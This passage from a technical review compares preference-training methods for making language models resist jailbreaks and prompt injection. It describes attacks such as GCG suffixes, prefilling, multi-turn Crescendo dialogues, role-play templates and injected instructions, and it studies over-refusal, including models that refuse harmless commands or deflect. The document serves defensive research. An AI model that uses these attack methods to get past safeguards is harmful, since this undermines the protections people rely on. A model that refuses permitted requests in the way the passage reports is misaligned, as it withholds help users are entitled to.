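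| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.60 | 1.04 | 0.58 | 1.23 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.42 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.82 | 1.36 |

AW-DPO's large gains over DPO are on Llama-2 and Mistral and come mainly from translated requests. On the two newer Llama models, the average improved by less than half a percentage point. On Llama-2, AW-DPO did slightly worse than DPO on plain requests (8.41% against DPO's 6.59%) and on persuasive ones.

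The DPO baseline also seems to start from a model without reasoning training, because Hu and colleagues compare its general ability with the ordinary safety-trained model's. If so, the table combines the effects of reasoning and the new weights. They report that AW-DPO also beat DPO on Llama-3.1-8B when both used the same dataset, which is a better test.

Fixing mismatches can't account for most of the improvement over supervised training. Removing 15% of Llama-2's failures would lower its failure rate from 7.57% to about 6.4%, not to 3.41%. The rest presumably comes from preference training in general. The results for general ability are also uncertain, because the DPO rows for Llama-2 and Mistral contain identical figures, probably through a copying error.

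### Suan

Cherednichenko and Klypa make nearly the reverse of the complaint about fading. They argue that DPO keeps optimizing pairs the model already gets right, which drives it away from the reference model and causes over-refusal and poorer answers. Their method, Suan, has two terms:

L(Suan) = −log σ( log π(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x) + τ ) + β · R

R = sum over y⁺ and y⁻ of log cosh( ½ · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) )

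The first term uses the model's current preference instead of its change from the reference. The second increases when either response's probability rises or falls from its original value. Lowering both probabilities by the same factor leaves DPO's margin unchanged but increases R, so Suan discourages this displacement. The pull toward the original probabilities never exceeds β/2 for each response, which keeps it from dominating training.

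Both complaints about DPO's timing can be true, because DPO weights each pair by how much the model's preference has changed since training began. Suppose the refusal starts 40 units of log-probability ahead of the harmful answer on one prompt and 18 units behind on another. Once training has moved both 5 units towards the refusal, DPO gives both pairs a weight of 0.38 at β = 0.1, although the model now favours the refusal by 45 units on the first and the harmful answer by 13 on the second. Suan's preference term would give almost no weight to the first pair and nearly full weight to the second.

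This looks well suited to attacked prompts, since the weight no longer depends on which prompt the reference model reads. However, a response's raw probability falls as it gets longer. A harmful answer of 300 tokens, each with a probability of 80%, has a log-probability of −67. A short refusal at −20 is far more likely than that exact text, so Suan's preference term would give the pair almost no weight, even if the model nearly always complies using different wording. Subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities, as DPO does, largely removes this effect.

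Cherednichenko and Klypa trained eight base models on PKU-SafeRLHF. They report that DPO and SafeDPO, a variant that adds a safety offset to the margin, resisted harmful requests best but refused too many harmless ones and gave poorer answers. IPO avoided most of these problems but improved safety only slightly. Suan came close to DPO's safety while keeping over-refusal low and answer quality high. On Gemma-2, the probability of the preferred responses fell sharply with DPO and SafeDPO but not with Suan.

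The comparison favours Suan somewhat, because Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned its settings but used published defaults for the other methods. They tested safety on harmful instructions from standard benchmarks and left robustness to adversarial jailbreaks for future work.

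## Whether robustness extends to unseen attacks

Developers can't train a model on every jailbreak, so a defence also has to work on attacks that weren't in the training data. One argument for preference losses is that they teach a model to avoid harmful answers as well as to produce refusals, which should help against any kind of attack. The evidence is mixed, partly because researchers use "unseen" to mean different things.

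### Four kinds of unseen attack

| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| Request | A model trained to refuse questions about explosives receives one about fraud |
| Attack family | A model trained on role-play prompts receives a meaningless GCG suffix |
| Adaptation | An attacker optimizes prompts against the finished model |
| Format | An attacker supplies the first words of the answer, or spreads the request over ten messages |

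An attack can be unseen because it uses new requests, belongs to a new attack family, or adapts to the model being tested. A model can withstand one of these kinds and fail on another, and many tests combine several. If researchers add GCG suffixes made on another model to requests from HarmBench, they test new requests and possibly a new attack family, but not adaptation. An adaptive attack can belong to a family the model trained on. CAPO trains on perturbed embeddings, so its success against text jailbreaks is mainly evidence about new attack families.

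### What a fair comparison holds equal

An experiment can show that the loss caused a difference in robustness only if it trains both models on the same prompts, including the attacked ones, and the same safe answers. The training data can't match completely, because only the preference loss uses harmful answers.

Training should also use similar amounts of compute for both models. For each prompt, DPO processes two answers and needs their probabilities under both the trained model and the reference model, while refusal training processes one answer with one model, so DPO uses more compute over the same number of training steps. In an adaptive test, the attacker should have the same budget against each model.

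The models being compared must also have matching over-refusal rates, which training settings can change even when the loss stays the same. *QA-LIGN* reports that a smaller batch size may make a DPO-trained model safer but leaves it less helpful on harmless prompts. None of the experiments below meets all these conditions.

### New requests

Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, tested whether DPO training on one kind of harm carries over to others. They trained three models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on data from only one domain (cybercrime, physical harm or toxicity), then tested them on the other domains and on harmful requests in general. DPO transferred better overall than three methods that alter a model's internal activations while it writes, especially from a single domain to harmful requests in general. The experiment had no model trained only on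 refusals, so it shows that DPO generalizes across subjects but not that it does so better than refusal training.

Safety learned through supervised training can also carry over to new requests. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned the base version of Llama-2-7B on answers written by Llama-2-7B-Chat, the safety-trained version. On plain harmful requests from five test sets, the fine-tuned model gave fewer harmful answers on average than Starling-7B-β, whose developers used preference training for safety.

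DPO can also fail on requests from its training data. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to use DPO to make a small Brazilian-Portuguese model refuse harmful requests, none of which stopped it from complying. In one attempt, training separated almost every preference pair correctly and by a large margin, yet the answers the model generated didn't change, even on the training prompts. The paper attributes this to a small dataset and the model's strong initial tendency to comply.

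### Prefilled answers and long dialogues

Zhao and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison of the losses. They collected 400 harmful requests and, for each one, obtained a safe answer from the original model and a harmful answer from a copy they had trained to comply. They then trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B with different losses for ten passes through these data and 400 ordinary instructions.

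The table gives attack success rates in percent. Its last column gives the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that each model refused. "Refusal" is supervised training that includes the augmentation described for DOOR, which trains the model to refuse after the first few words of a harmful answer. Other researchers released the circuit-breaker model.

| Model | Training | Prefilling | Dialogues | GCG | AutoDAN | Harmless prompts refused |
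|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | none added | 54.7 | 52.1 | 30.7 | 19.8 | 40.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | Refusal | 7.1 | 51.1 | 14.3 | 13.6 | 39.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | DPO | 21.0 | 52.1 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | DOOR | 5.5 | 48.9 | 9.3 | 9.5 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | W-DOOR | 3.4 | 44.7 | 9.3 | 8.8 | 44.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | Circuit breakers | 33.8 | 21.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 40.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | none added | 34.6 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 9.8 | 42.2 |
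| Gemma-2-2B | Refusal | 1.0 | 50.5 | 15.6 | 2.0 | 40.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | DPO | 6.0 | 44.6 | 14.8 | 4.8 | 43.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | DOOR | 0.9 | 52.5 | 10.6 | 1.5 | 40.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | W-DOOR | 0.5 | 34.7 | 10.3 | 2.0 | 44.0 |

The prefilling attack supplied between 3 and 25 tokens of a harmful answer to requests held out from training. It succeeded three times as often against DPO as against refusal training on Llama, and six times as often on Gemma. However, the refusal-trained models had been trained on this format, so only the requests were new to them. Zhao and colleagues don't make clear whether the DPO models in the table had been trained on it too. Such training helps DPO less, so refusal training probably does have an advantage here, though perhaps a smaller one than the table shows.

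Negative preference optimization, which only lowers the probability of the harmful answer, gave prefilling results closer to DPO's than refusal training did. This is consistent with the gradient argument that DPO does little to teach a model to refuse once a harmful answer has begun. Zhao and colleagues also measured how much each model's next-token predictions differed from the original model's. DPO and negative preference optimization mainly changed predictions for the first few tokens of the response, while refusal training with harmful openings also changed predictions for later tokens. An attacker can bypass a defence that acts mostly on the first few tokens by supplying those tokens.

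Training with the four losses included no long dialogues. This test used Crescendo, an automated attack that turns each request into a conversation of up to ten turns that begins innocently and becomes more harmful. The rates for Llama correspond to a set of 94 dialogues, of which DPO stopped no more than the original model did and refusal training stopped one more. On Gemma, DPO stopped about six more dialogues per 100 than refusal training did. The ranking of the losses is therefore not consistent across the two models.

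W-DOOR did best of the four on both models. Zhao and colleagues report that it became more robust as dialogues grew longer, while the other methods tended to become less robust. But only four of the Llama dialogues had eight or more turns, so there is little evidence for the trend at that length. The intermediate replies all came from the original model, so the attacker could not react when a defended model behaved differently, and a live attacker would probably succeed more often.

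### New attack families

The GCG and AutoDAN columns show results for new requests and new attack families together, because the training data contained no optimized prompts. Against GCG, DPO and refusal training were within about a point of each other on both models. Against AutoDAN, they were level on Llama, and refusal training was slightly ahead on Gemma. DPO generalized no better than refusal training to these attacks, and it refused more harmless prompts.

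The comparison between DOOR and refusal training is the experiment's best evidence that training against harmful answers helps with an unfamiliar attack. Adding DOOR's suppression term to the refusal loss lowered GCG's success rate by five percentage points on each model, from 14.3% to 9.3% on one and from 15.6% to 10.6% on the other, while over-refusal rose by about one point or less. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the extra term also gave safety more total weight relative to the ordinary instructions. More training towards refusal alone might have had a similar effect.

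Zhao and colleagues optimized the GCG and AutoDAN prompts on the original models and then reused them on every trained version. Such prompts can stop working just because the weights have changed. Meade and colleagues found that suffixes optimized on Llama-2-7B-Chat failed on Llama-2-13B-Chat, and vice versa, although both models belong to the same family. The five-point gain may therefore shrink or disappear if the attacker optimizes prompts against the DOOR model.

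Zhao and colleagues conclude that the methods rank consistently across attacks and that prefilling results indicate general robustness. The circuit-breaker model is a clear exception, with one of the worst prefilling rates in the table but by far the lowest rates for dialogues, GCG and AutoDAN. Its developers trained it on data in the style of HarmBench, which may have made the GCG and AutoDAN tests easier for it. Even so, a developer who chose among these defences by prefilling results would reject the one that did best on the other three tests.

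Guan and colleagues also trained the same three models with DPO on general safety pairs and tested them on two well-known jailbreak templates written by people. AIM asks the model to play an amoral character, and refusal suppression forbids the usual phrases of refusal. The average attack success rate fell from 41.1% to 2.7% for AIM and from 28.8% to 1.7% for refusal suppression. Both templates are fixed, so these results show robustness to familiar public attacks rather than to an attacker who can adapt.

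Further training on harmless instructions removed much of that protection, raising AIM's success rate against the DPO models to 43.6%. The same training raised the rate to 73.5% for models that had never received DPO. An attack that a model has learned to resist can therefore start working again after an ordinary update.

Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, compared losses during this later kind of training. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics, engineering, legal and cybersecurity data, and tested it with five fixed jailbreak prompts, including DAN and a translation into Zulu. Averaged over different amounts of training, attack success rates for supervised training and DPO were 8.5% and 9.1% after mathematics, 11.9% and 10.9% after engineering, 12.3% for both after law, and 12.4% and 11.6% after cybersecurity. Each figure has a margin of error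 of one to two points, so the averages show no difference between the two losses.

The data differed slightly because DPO's rejected answers included unsafe responses. DPO therefore had safety information that supervised training lacked, but still did no better. The printed DPO loss also omits the reference model, so it is uncertain whether the experiment tested standard DPO.

Vennemeyer and colleagues found that, with large amounts of training, attack success was lower for ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization), which combines a supervised loss on the preferred answer with a preference term. DOOR has a similar structure, so this result is consistent with DOOR's. ORPO's average attack success rate was clearly the lowest only after training on mathematics, at 6.8%, and was within a point of supervised training's on the other subjects. The training was meant to teach a subject, not safety,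 so the study shows how well existing refusals survive under each loss, but not which loss is best for creating them.

### Attacks adapted to the defended model

Meade and colleagues report the largest difference between preference training and supervised training. They used GCG to optimize a single 20-token suffix, called a trigger, to work on 25 harmful requests at once. They repeated the search three times for each model, with a limit of 24 hours per search. They then measured how much adding the trigger increased the share of harmful answers.

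After 100 steps of the search, the triggers had raised this share by at least 40 percentage points on most of the models trained only by fine-tuning. They had no effect yet on Llama-2-7B-Chat or Starling-7B-β, which had both received preference training for safety. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, the finished triggers raised the share by an average of only four points. Two of the three triggers produced no harmful answers, so the third must have worked on about three requests out of 25.

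The imitation of Llama-2-7B-Chat was among the models that broke quickly. It had learned from the chat model's answers to refuse plain requests, but had not acquired the chat model's resistance to triggers. Its good results on new requests therefore did not reveal its weakness to adaptive attacks.

These comparisons don't isolate the preference loss, because the models also differ in developer, data and amount of safety work. Of the 13 released models, the Llama 2 chat models, Gemma and Starling had preference training, but several of them had also gone through extensive human red-teaming. Koala and Vicuna were mainly trained to imitate the conversations of other chatbots. Even the model that imitates Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained on ordinary user conversations, not on the attacks and corrections used to train its teacher. Red-teaming alone could make a large difference, because it supplies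 examples of attacks to train on. OpenChat-3.5-7B also resisted triggers made on other models, even though it had no preference training for safety.

Meade and colleagues trained one matched pair from a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the HH-RLHF dataset, using supervised training for one copy and DPO for the other. GCG broke the DPO copy as fast as the supervised one, with a similar final success rate. Meade and colleagues suggest that the model or the dataset was too small for DPO to work well. HH-RLHF's unreliable safety labels are another possible cause. This result doesn't refute the larger pattern, but it comes from the only comparison in the study that changes only the loss, and it shows no advantage for preference training.

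The search also had a harder task than many attackers face. A trigger had to work on 25 requests at once, whereas an attacker who wants only one request answered can optimize a suffix for that request alone. A search that fails after 24 hours shows that such triggers are hard to find, but they may still exist.

A preference loss has its clearest advantage under adaptive attack in prompt injection. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO with StruQ, an earlier supervised defence. Both defences train on inputs that contain a trusted instruction and data with another instruction hidden in it. StruQ trains the model to answer the trusted instruction. SecAlign uses the ordinary DPO loss, with the answer to the trusted instruction as the chosen response and the answer to the hidden instruction as the rejected one.

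The training attacks were simple. Most just added an instruction to the end of the data, and the rest first inserted a fake answer so that the original task would seem finished. Chen and colleagues then tested each trained model with GCG and two other methods that optimize the injected text. The table gives the percentage success rate of the strongest of the three.

| Model | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
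|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 89 | 27 | 1 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 97 | 45 | 8 |

SecAlign did well against test attacks that came from new families and also targeted the defended models. On a Llama-7B model, Chen and colleagues also measured the average log-probability of the answer to the hidden instruction. It was about −140 after StruQ and −300 after SecAlign, while the probability of the correct answer stayed much the same. Training directly against the rejected answer therefore suppressed it far more than supervised training on the correct answer did.

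The comparison between SecAlign and StruQ has some gaps. The main test used a single hidden instruction, to print the word "Hacked", on 208 examples. In another experiment, on base models, SecAlign's attack success rate was again less than a quarter of StruQ's. But the SecAlign models in that experiment had two rounds of training, ordinary supervised training and then DPO, while the StruQ models had only one supervised round.

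Prompt injection is also easier for a preference loss to address, for two reasons. First, the system marks where the trusted instruction ends and the data begin, so the model can learn to ignore instructions in the data. A jailbreak appears in the same place as any legitimate request, so the model has to recognize it from its meaning. Second, the two answers in a SecAlign pair usually concern unrelated tasks, so the pair is probably less prone to likelihood displacement than a deflection paired with a harmful answer.

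Later tests of StruQ and SecAlign were less favourable. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) tested the released Llama-3-8B versions of both defences on two other benchmarks. GCG's effectiveness differed substantially from what was originally reported, and adaptive attacks weakened both defences further. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The low success rates of PAIR and TAP against AdvGame, and of GCG against SecAlign, therefore apply to those attacks at the budgets tested.

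### How the evaluator changes the result

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automatic evaluators with human labels on two sets of responses to jailbreaks. The first, JailbreakQR, has 400 responses, including refusals. The second, JailMeter-Eva, has 330 and leaves out refusals, so it concentrates on answers whose harmfulness is less obvious.

JADES, which divides a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the response answers each one, was the most accurate evaluator on both sets. It agreed with people on 92.3% of JailbreakQR. StrongReject, which first checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the answer is, agreed on 89.5%, and HarmBench's classifier agreed on 88.3%. JADES and JailbreakQR come from the same earlier work, which could favour JADES on that set, but JADES also led on the other set.

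High overall agreement with human labels can hide large errors. On JailMeter-Eva, the JailbreakBench evaluator agreed with the human labels 85.5% of the time, but only 64.7% of the responses it counted as successful attacks were labelled successful by people. The published percentages imply that it counted about 85 successes and people counted about 73, with only about 55 in common. Its success rate of 26% would still look close to the 22% from human labels, because many of its false positives and missed successes cancel out. A defence that changed the style of the answers could change how many errors of each kind the evaluator makes, which could look like a change in the model's safety.

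False positives matter most when a defence works well. On JailbreakQR, JADES counted 5.8% of failed attacks as successful and, judging from the other published figures, detected about 90% of successful ones. Suppose two defended models truly give harmful answers 1% and 5% of the time. An evaluator with these error rates would report about 6.6% and 10%, so the second model's rate would look about 1.5 times the first's instead of five times. The error would probably be smaller for a model that gives short, obvious refusals, which are easy to classify. Deflections are harder to classify, so a model trained to deflect may look less safe than an equally safe one that refuses bluntly.

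Mu gave five of the evaluators the same underlying language model so that only their procedures would differ. The results are therefore better evidence about the procedures than about the evaluators as released. Both sets of responses are also small and entirely in English.

The studies in this section each used a different standard for a successful attack. Meade and colleagues ran Llama Guard, a moderation model, on the first 64 tokens of each answer and counted harmful text whether or not it answered the request. In SecAlign's main test, an attack succeeded if the answer began with "Hacked". This criterion leaves little room for error but covers only the instruction to produce that word.

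Even within one study, the standard can change from test to test. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge throughout but gave it different instructions. After a GCG or AutoDAN attack, an answer had to be a clear and more than minimal example of the harmful behaviour, whereas after a dialogue it only had to help the attacker indirectly "in any way". This looser standard may partly explain the much higher rates for dialogues.

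Zhao and colleagues kept only dialogues in which Crescendo's own evaluator had found a harmful answer from the original model. When they retested the original models on these dialogues, GPT-4o-mini found a harmful answer in only 52% of cases for Llama and 55% for Gemma. The models may have answered differently the second time, or the two evaluators may have disagreed. Either way, the absolute rates are uncertain. Comparisons between losses are safer because the same evaluator scored every trained model on the same dialogues.

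### Why the studies disagree

Preference training looks much better than supervised training in *SecAlign* but no better in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. The supervised baselines are a more likely reason than the evaluators, which can't explain the difference because each study judged both losses by one standard. StruQ, the supervised baseline in *SecAlign*, never trains on the unwanted answer. Zhao and colleagues' refusal loss trains the model to refuse after the opening of a harmful answer, so it already uses some of the information that normally only a preference loss would use. In this comparison, the text included in supervised training may matter as much as the choice of loss.

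The attacks also act at different points in the answer. GCG searches for a prompt that makes the model begin with an agreeable phrase such as "Sure, here is". DPO changes the first few tokens most, so it may make that beginning hard to obtain. A prefilling attack supplies the beginning, so the model has to refuse partway through the answer, which DPO does little to teach. This could explain why preference-trained models resist optimized triggers in one study and do badly under prefilling in another. Zhao and colleagues did not find the expected advantage for DPO against GCG, but they did not adapt their suffixes to the trained models, so their results are a weak test of this explanation.

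"Preference training" covers very different amounts of work. For the Llama 2 chat models, it was part of a large safety programme in which people searched for failures, while Zhao and colleagues did a single run on 400 pairs. A programme that keeps finding new harmful answers gives the model far more to learn from during preference training.

To test this directly, researchers could train two 7- or 8-billion-parameter models on the same attacked prompts, safe answers and harmful openings, one with a refusal loss and the other with DPO. They would then select versions with equal over-refusal and run prefilling and a fresh GCG search against each. Meade and colleagues ran a fresh search on a matched pair, but used a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues used larger models and better pairs, but reused old suffixes.

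## The cost in helpfulness and over-refusal

A model that refuses more requests will usually have a lower attack success rate, whether or not it has become better at recognizing harm. Training against jailbreaks can make a model lose knowledge or skill, write worse answers, or refuse harmless requests. Researchers usually measure knowledge with multiple-choice exams such as MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and ARC, a set of school science questions. They measure answer quality by having a language model grade open-ended answers, as in MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Over-refusal needs its own tests, because a model can do well on all of these benchmarks and still refuse ordinary requests.

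### High exam scores from a model that won't tell a story

Xhonneux and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained with R2D2, the method that uses GCG suffixes. It scored 61.7% on MMLU, slightly higher than the ordinary Zephyr-7B, but carried out only 17 of 40 harmless commands, such as "Tell me a story".

The two tests formatted the model's input differently. Chat products wrap each message in a chat template, a set of fixed markers that show where the user's text ends and the reply begins. Safety tests normally include the template, but the standard versions of MMLU and ARC leave it out. A model can therefore refuse most requests in chat without scoring any lower on MMLU or ARC.

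The next table shows MMLU scores in percent, MT-Bench scores out of 10, and two counts of refusals with the template on. The last column is out of 5,700 questions.

| Model | Training | MMLU | MT-Bench | Harmless commands refused (of 40) | MMLU questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | none | 69.4 | 8.14 | 1 | 0 |
| Phi-3-mini | CAT | 67.3 | 7.39 | 14 | 20 |
| Phi-3-mini | CAPO | 67.2 | 7.53 | 4 | 2 |
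| Gemma-2B | none | 38.9 | 5.76 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-2B | CAT | 38.3 | 4.64 | 0 | 5 |
| Gemma-2B | CAPO | 37.5 | 4.58 | 0 | 0 |
| Zephyr-7B | none | 60.3 | 7.28 | 0 | 0 |
| Zephyr-7B | R2D2 | 61.7 | 5.74 | 23 | 308 |

Phi-3-mini scores almost the same on MMLU with CAT and CAPO, but it refused 14 harmless commands with CAT and only 4 with CAPO. Gemma refused none of the commands with either method, but its MT-Bench score fell by about a fifth with both.

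Adding the template to MMLU would reveal only part of the problem. The R2D2 model refused 5.4% of the exam questions but 57.5% of the commands, so refusals could lower its MMLU score by about five points at most.

ARC scores can also change for reasons that have little to do with knowledge. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with CAPO's loss but no attacks, its scores on the two parts of ARC rose by 9.4 and 10.7 points. Training on refusals of harmful requests can't have taught the model school science, but ARC compares the probabilities of the possible answers, and any fine-tuning can shift those.

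### Refusing by sentence form

The R2D2 model refused both "Tell me a story" and "Tell me how to build a bomb". It answered both when the user began with "Could you please". HarmBench's training requests are nearly all commands, so a model can lower its loss by refusing commands without learning which subjects are dangerous. A request's sentence form is probably also easier to learn than whether the request is harmful.

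This shortcut causes errors in both directions. The model refuses harmless commands, and an attacker can get around the refusal by being polite.

On the polite version of HarmBench, however, the R2D2 model gave harmful answers to 5 of 40 requests (12.5%), compared with 52.5% for the ordinary Zephyr. It must have relied on something besides sentence form to resist most of the others, although the automatic judge missed some harmful answers in this test.

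Harmless training data didn't prevent the model from learning the shortcut of refusing every command. In R2D2, 224 of the 256 examples in each batch came from ordinary conversations. Those conversations presumably contained few short commands, so training would rarely have penalized this shortcut.

### Can the reference model replace harmless data?

Xhonneux and colleagues claim that CAPO's reference model removes the need to train on harmless conversations. The Phi-3-mini results support this. CAPO caused fewer refusals than CAT, even though seven-eighths of CAT's training data was harmless.

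The loss compares the trained model with the reference only on harmful requests, because CAPO trains on nothing else, so no term in it increases when the model refuses a harmless request, such as one to tell a story. IPO's finite target for the margin is more likely than this comparison to protect against over-refusal, though that target grows without limit as β approaches zero.

The researchers tested this dependence by training seven versions of Gemma with different values of β and ε, the maximum size of the attack. They measured robustness by GCG's loss, which is higher when harmful answers are harder to obtain. As β rose from about 0 to 0.5, GCG's loss fell from 6.1 to 0.8, and MMLU accuracy rose from about 25%, the score expected from guessing on four-option questions, to 38%. The reference model therefore preserved knowledge only when β was large enough, and the settings that preserved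 more knowledge made the model less robust.

The main text and the appendix disagree about the effect of ε. According to the main text, larger attacks in training make the model more robust and less useful. The appendix describes the opposite trend, with GCG's loss falling from 14.9 to nearly 0 and MMLU rising from 0 to 39% as ε rises from 0.0125 to 0.1. The appendix may have the direction reversed. Either way, one setting produced a model that scored zero on MMLU, which is worse than guessing and suggests that it no longer gave usable answers.

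The claim therefore holds for well-chosen settings and for refusals of simple commands, but not for answer quality, since MT-Bench scores fell for both models. It may not hold for other models, since Zephyr answered fewer than half of a set of simple harmless questions after training with CAPO and WARDEN.

### How many refusals APL adds

On Mistral-7B, Wang and colleagues report that the refusal rate on XSTest rose from 20.00% to 29.33% with plain DPO and to 40.89% with APL. The other measures changed much less. MT-Bench fell from 6.78 to 6.59, and APL's answers beat the original model's in 46.52% of AlpacaEval comparisons, where 50% would be a tie. In the abstract, they cite these two results as evidence of competitive utility but don't mention refusals. They acknowledge in the limitations section that false refusals increased.

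To see what such rates could mean in use, suppose a model receives 100 GCG attacks and 10,000 harmless requests like those in XSTest.

| Training | Fewer successful attacks | More refusals of harmless requests | Extra refusals per attack stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 9 | 933 | 107 |
| APL | 26 | 2,089 | 80 |

APL adds more than twice as many refusals as DPO, but fewer for each GCG attack it stops. If the attacks are 100 direct harmful requests instead, DPO adds fewer refusals per attack stopped, 39 compared with 46 for APL. The ratios also depend on the invented numbers of requests, so they are useful only for comparing the two methods. Most everyday requests don't resemble XSTest's, so a model would refuse far fewer of them.

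A more serious problem is that Wang and colleagues' XSTest refusal rates probably include refusals of harmful prompts, which are desirable. They say they used XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, but 40.89% of 250 is not a whole number. XSTest also contains 200 harmful prompts, and 184 refusals out of all 450 prompts gives 40.89%. Nearly all the paper's XSTest rates correspond to a whole number of refusals out of 450.

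If so, APL added 94 refusals on Mistral, but the published rates don't show how many were mistakes. Assuming APL didn't make the model less likely to refuse either kind of prompt, the number of extra refusals per 10,000 harmless requests could be anywhere from 0 to 3,760.

This reading would also explain why Llama-3-8B had a refusal rate of 44.00% before any training. A model that refused all the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones would have a rate of 44.4%. After APL, Llama refused only seven more prompts, for a rate of 45.56%, but its answers won just 45.61% of AlpacaEval comparisons with the original model's. APL may therefore have reduced Llama's helpfulness mainly by making its answers worse.

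The XSTest rates in Zhao and colleagues' comparison of DPO with refusal training probably have the same problem. All nine distinct rates are possible with 450 prompts, but four are impossible with 250. The differences in over-refusal between those losses are therefore less certain than they appeared.

### Two tests of over-refusal that disagree

Paulus and colleagues' results for AdvGame are easier to interpret because they report harmless and harmful prompts separately. Compliance is the percentage of harmless prompts that the model answers as asked. Higher is better throughout the table. "Uncensored" is a version of Llama with its refusals removed.

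| Model | Training | MMLU | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | XSTest compliance | WildJailbreak compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 71.8 | 29.9 | 55.5 | 82.4 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Self-RedTeam | 71.9 | 28.6 | 52.2 | 82.8 | 98.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AdvGame | 71.8 | 27.6 | 61.3 | 81.2 | 94.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 69.3 | 29.9 | 33.6 | 84.4 | 98.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Uncensored | 65.5 | 27.2 | 24.1 | 84.8 | 99.6 |
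| Llama-3.1-8B | Self-RedTeam | 64.8 | 13.1 | 13.6 | 75.6 | 72.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvGame | 69.1 | 32.8 | 41.0 | 88.0 | 69.9 |

AdvGame kept most utility scores close to the original model's and raised some. However, Qwen's score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 68.1% to 64.5%.

On Llama, compliance rose from 84.4% to 88.0% on XSTest but fell from 98.8% to 69.9% on WildJailbreak's harmless prompts. Paulus and colleagues explain that XSTest measures lexical over-refusal, caused by words that sound dangerous, while the WildJailbreak prompts measure structural over-refusal, caused by a jailbreak-like form. A question about killing a Linux process could trigger the first kind, and a long role-play that ends with a request for a cake recipe could trigger the second.

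A defender could learn to handle one without the other. If the attacker wraps harmful requests in elaborate stories but leaves harmless ones fairly plain, the defender can learn to treat a story as a sign of harm. It could then answer a plain question about killing a process and still deflect the cake recipe. This resembles the sentence-form shortcut, with role-play in place of commands.

Paulus and colleagues blame the Llama attacker's limited range, which they think leaves out many harmless prompts that the defender would wrongly deflect. They note that Self-RedTeam also complied with the WildJailbreak prompts much less often on Llama than on Qwen. But each experiment changed the attacker and the defender together, so Llama might be more inclined to over-refuse as a defender. Training a Llama defender against a Qwen attacker would help separate these explanations.

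The improvement on XSTest, 9 prompts out of 250, is weaker evidence than the drop on WildJailbreak. The uncensored Llama complied with only 84.8% of the same XSTest prompts, although it gave harmful answers to 78.1% of HarmBench's plain requests. A model that rarely refuses shouldn't fail 15% of an over-refusal test, so some of those failures probably come from the judge or from weak answers.

With AdvGame, Llama's scores on the open-ended benchmarks AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard both rose, even though the model stopped complying with nearly a third of the harmless jailbreak-style prompts. This over-refusal didn't show up in the scores, presumably because the benchmarks contain few prompts of that kind.

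### Worse answers after Self-RedTeam

Self-RedTeam did broader damage to Llama. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 29.9 to 13.1, and its Arena-Hard score fell by more than half. The uncensored Llama did much better on both, so a model's refusals can change a lot without a similar drop in answer quality.

These figures come from a competing team, Paulus and colleagues, who trained the Llama version of Self-RedTeam themselves with the public code. For Qwen, they used a model that Self-RedTeam's developers had released, and its AlpacaEval score fell by only 1.3 points. Liu and colleagues warn that training on the game's rewards alone can lower AlpacaEval scores. They offer an extra loss term to prevent this, but Paulus and colleagues don't say whether their Llama run included it. Llama's large drop may therefore reflect missing or poorly chosen settings as much as the method itself.

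Liu and colleagues also say that the game's rewards produce models that rarely over-refuse. This claim agrees with the Qwen results but not with the Llama run, where compliance on WildJailbreak fell to 72.8%.

### Benign pairs, deflections and retention losses

Benign pairs address the cause of over-refusal most directly, because they lower the model's reward or raise its loss when it refuses a harmless prompt that looks harmful. They help only with the kinds of lookalike prompts in the training data. Paulus and colleagues suggest adding varied harmless prompts with a jailbreak-like structure when the attacker is weak, but they left these out of their own runs to study the attacker and defender in isolation.

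Over-refusal also depends on where the harmless label comes from. Self-RedTeam labels the rewritten prompt with a classifier. If a harmless rewrite looks dangerous and the classifier labels it harmful, the defender is rewarded for refusing it. The attacker also loses reward for such rewrites, because the classifier classifies them as no longer matching the original request. Training therefore tends to drop the harmless prompts that the defender most needs to train on. AdvGame takes the label from the seed prompt, so a suspicious-looking rewrite of a harmless seed still counts as harmless if the faithfulness judge accepts it.

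When a model mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one, deflecting does less harm than refusing, but it doesn't make such mistakes rarer. In one example from Paulus and colleagues, the attacker poses as a researcher who needs anonymized medical records for a study of smoking. The defender says it can't supply them, then explains how to approach the health authority and get ethics approval. A real researcher would find this useful. But someone who asks how to kill a Linux process and gets a history of operating systems still has no answer. A test that checks only for words such as "Sorry" would count that reply as compliance, so training on deflections makes over-refusal harder to measure.

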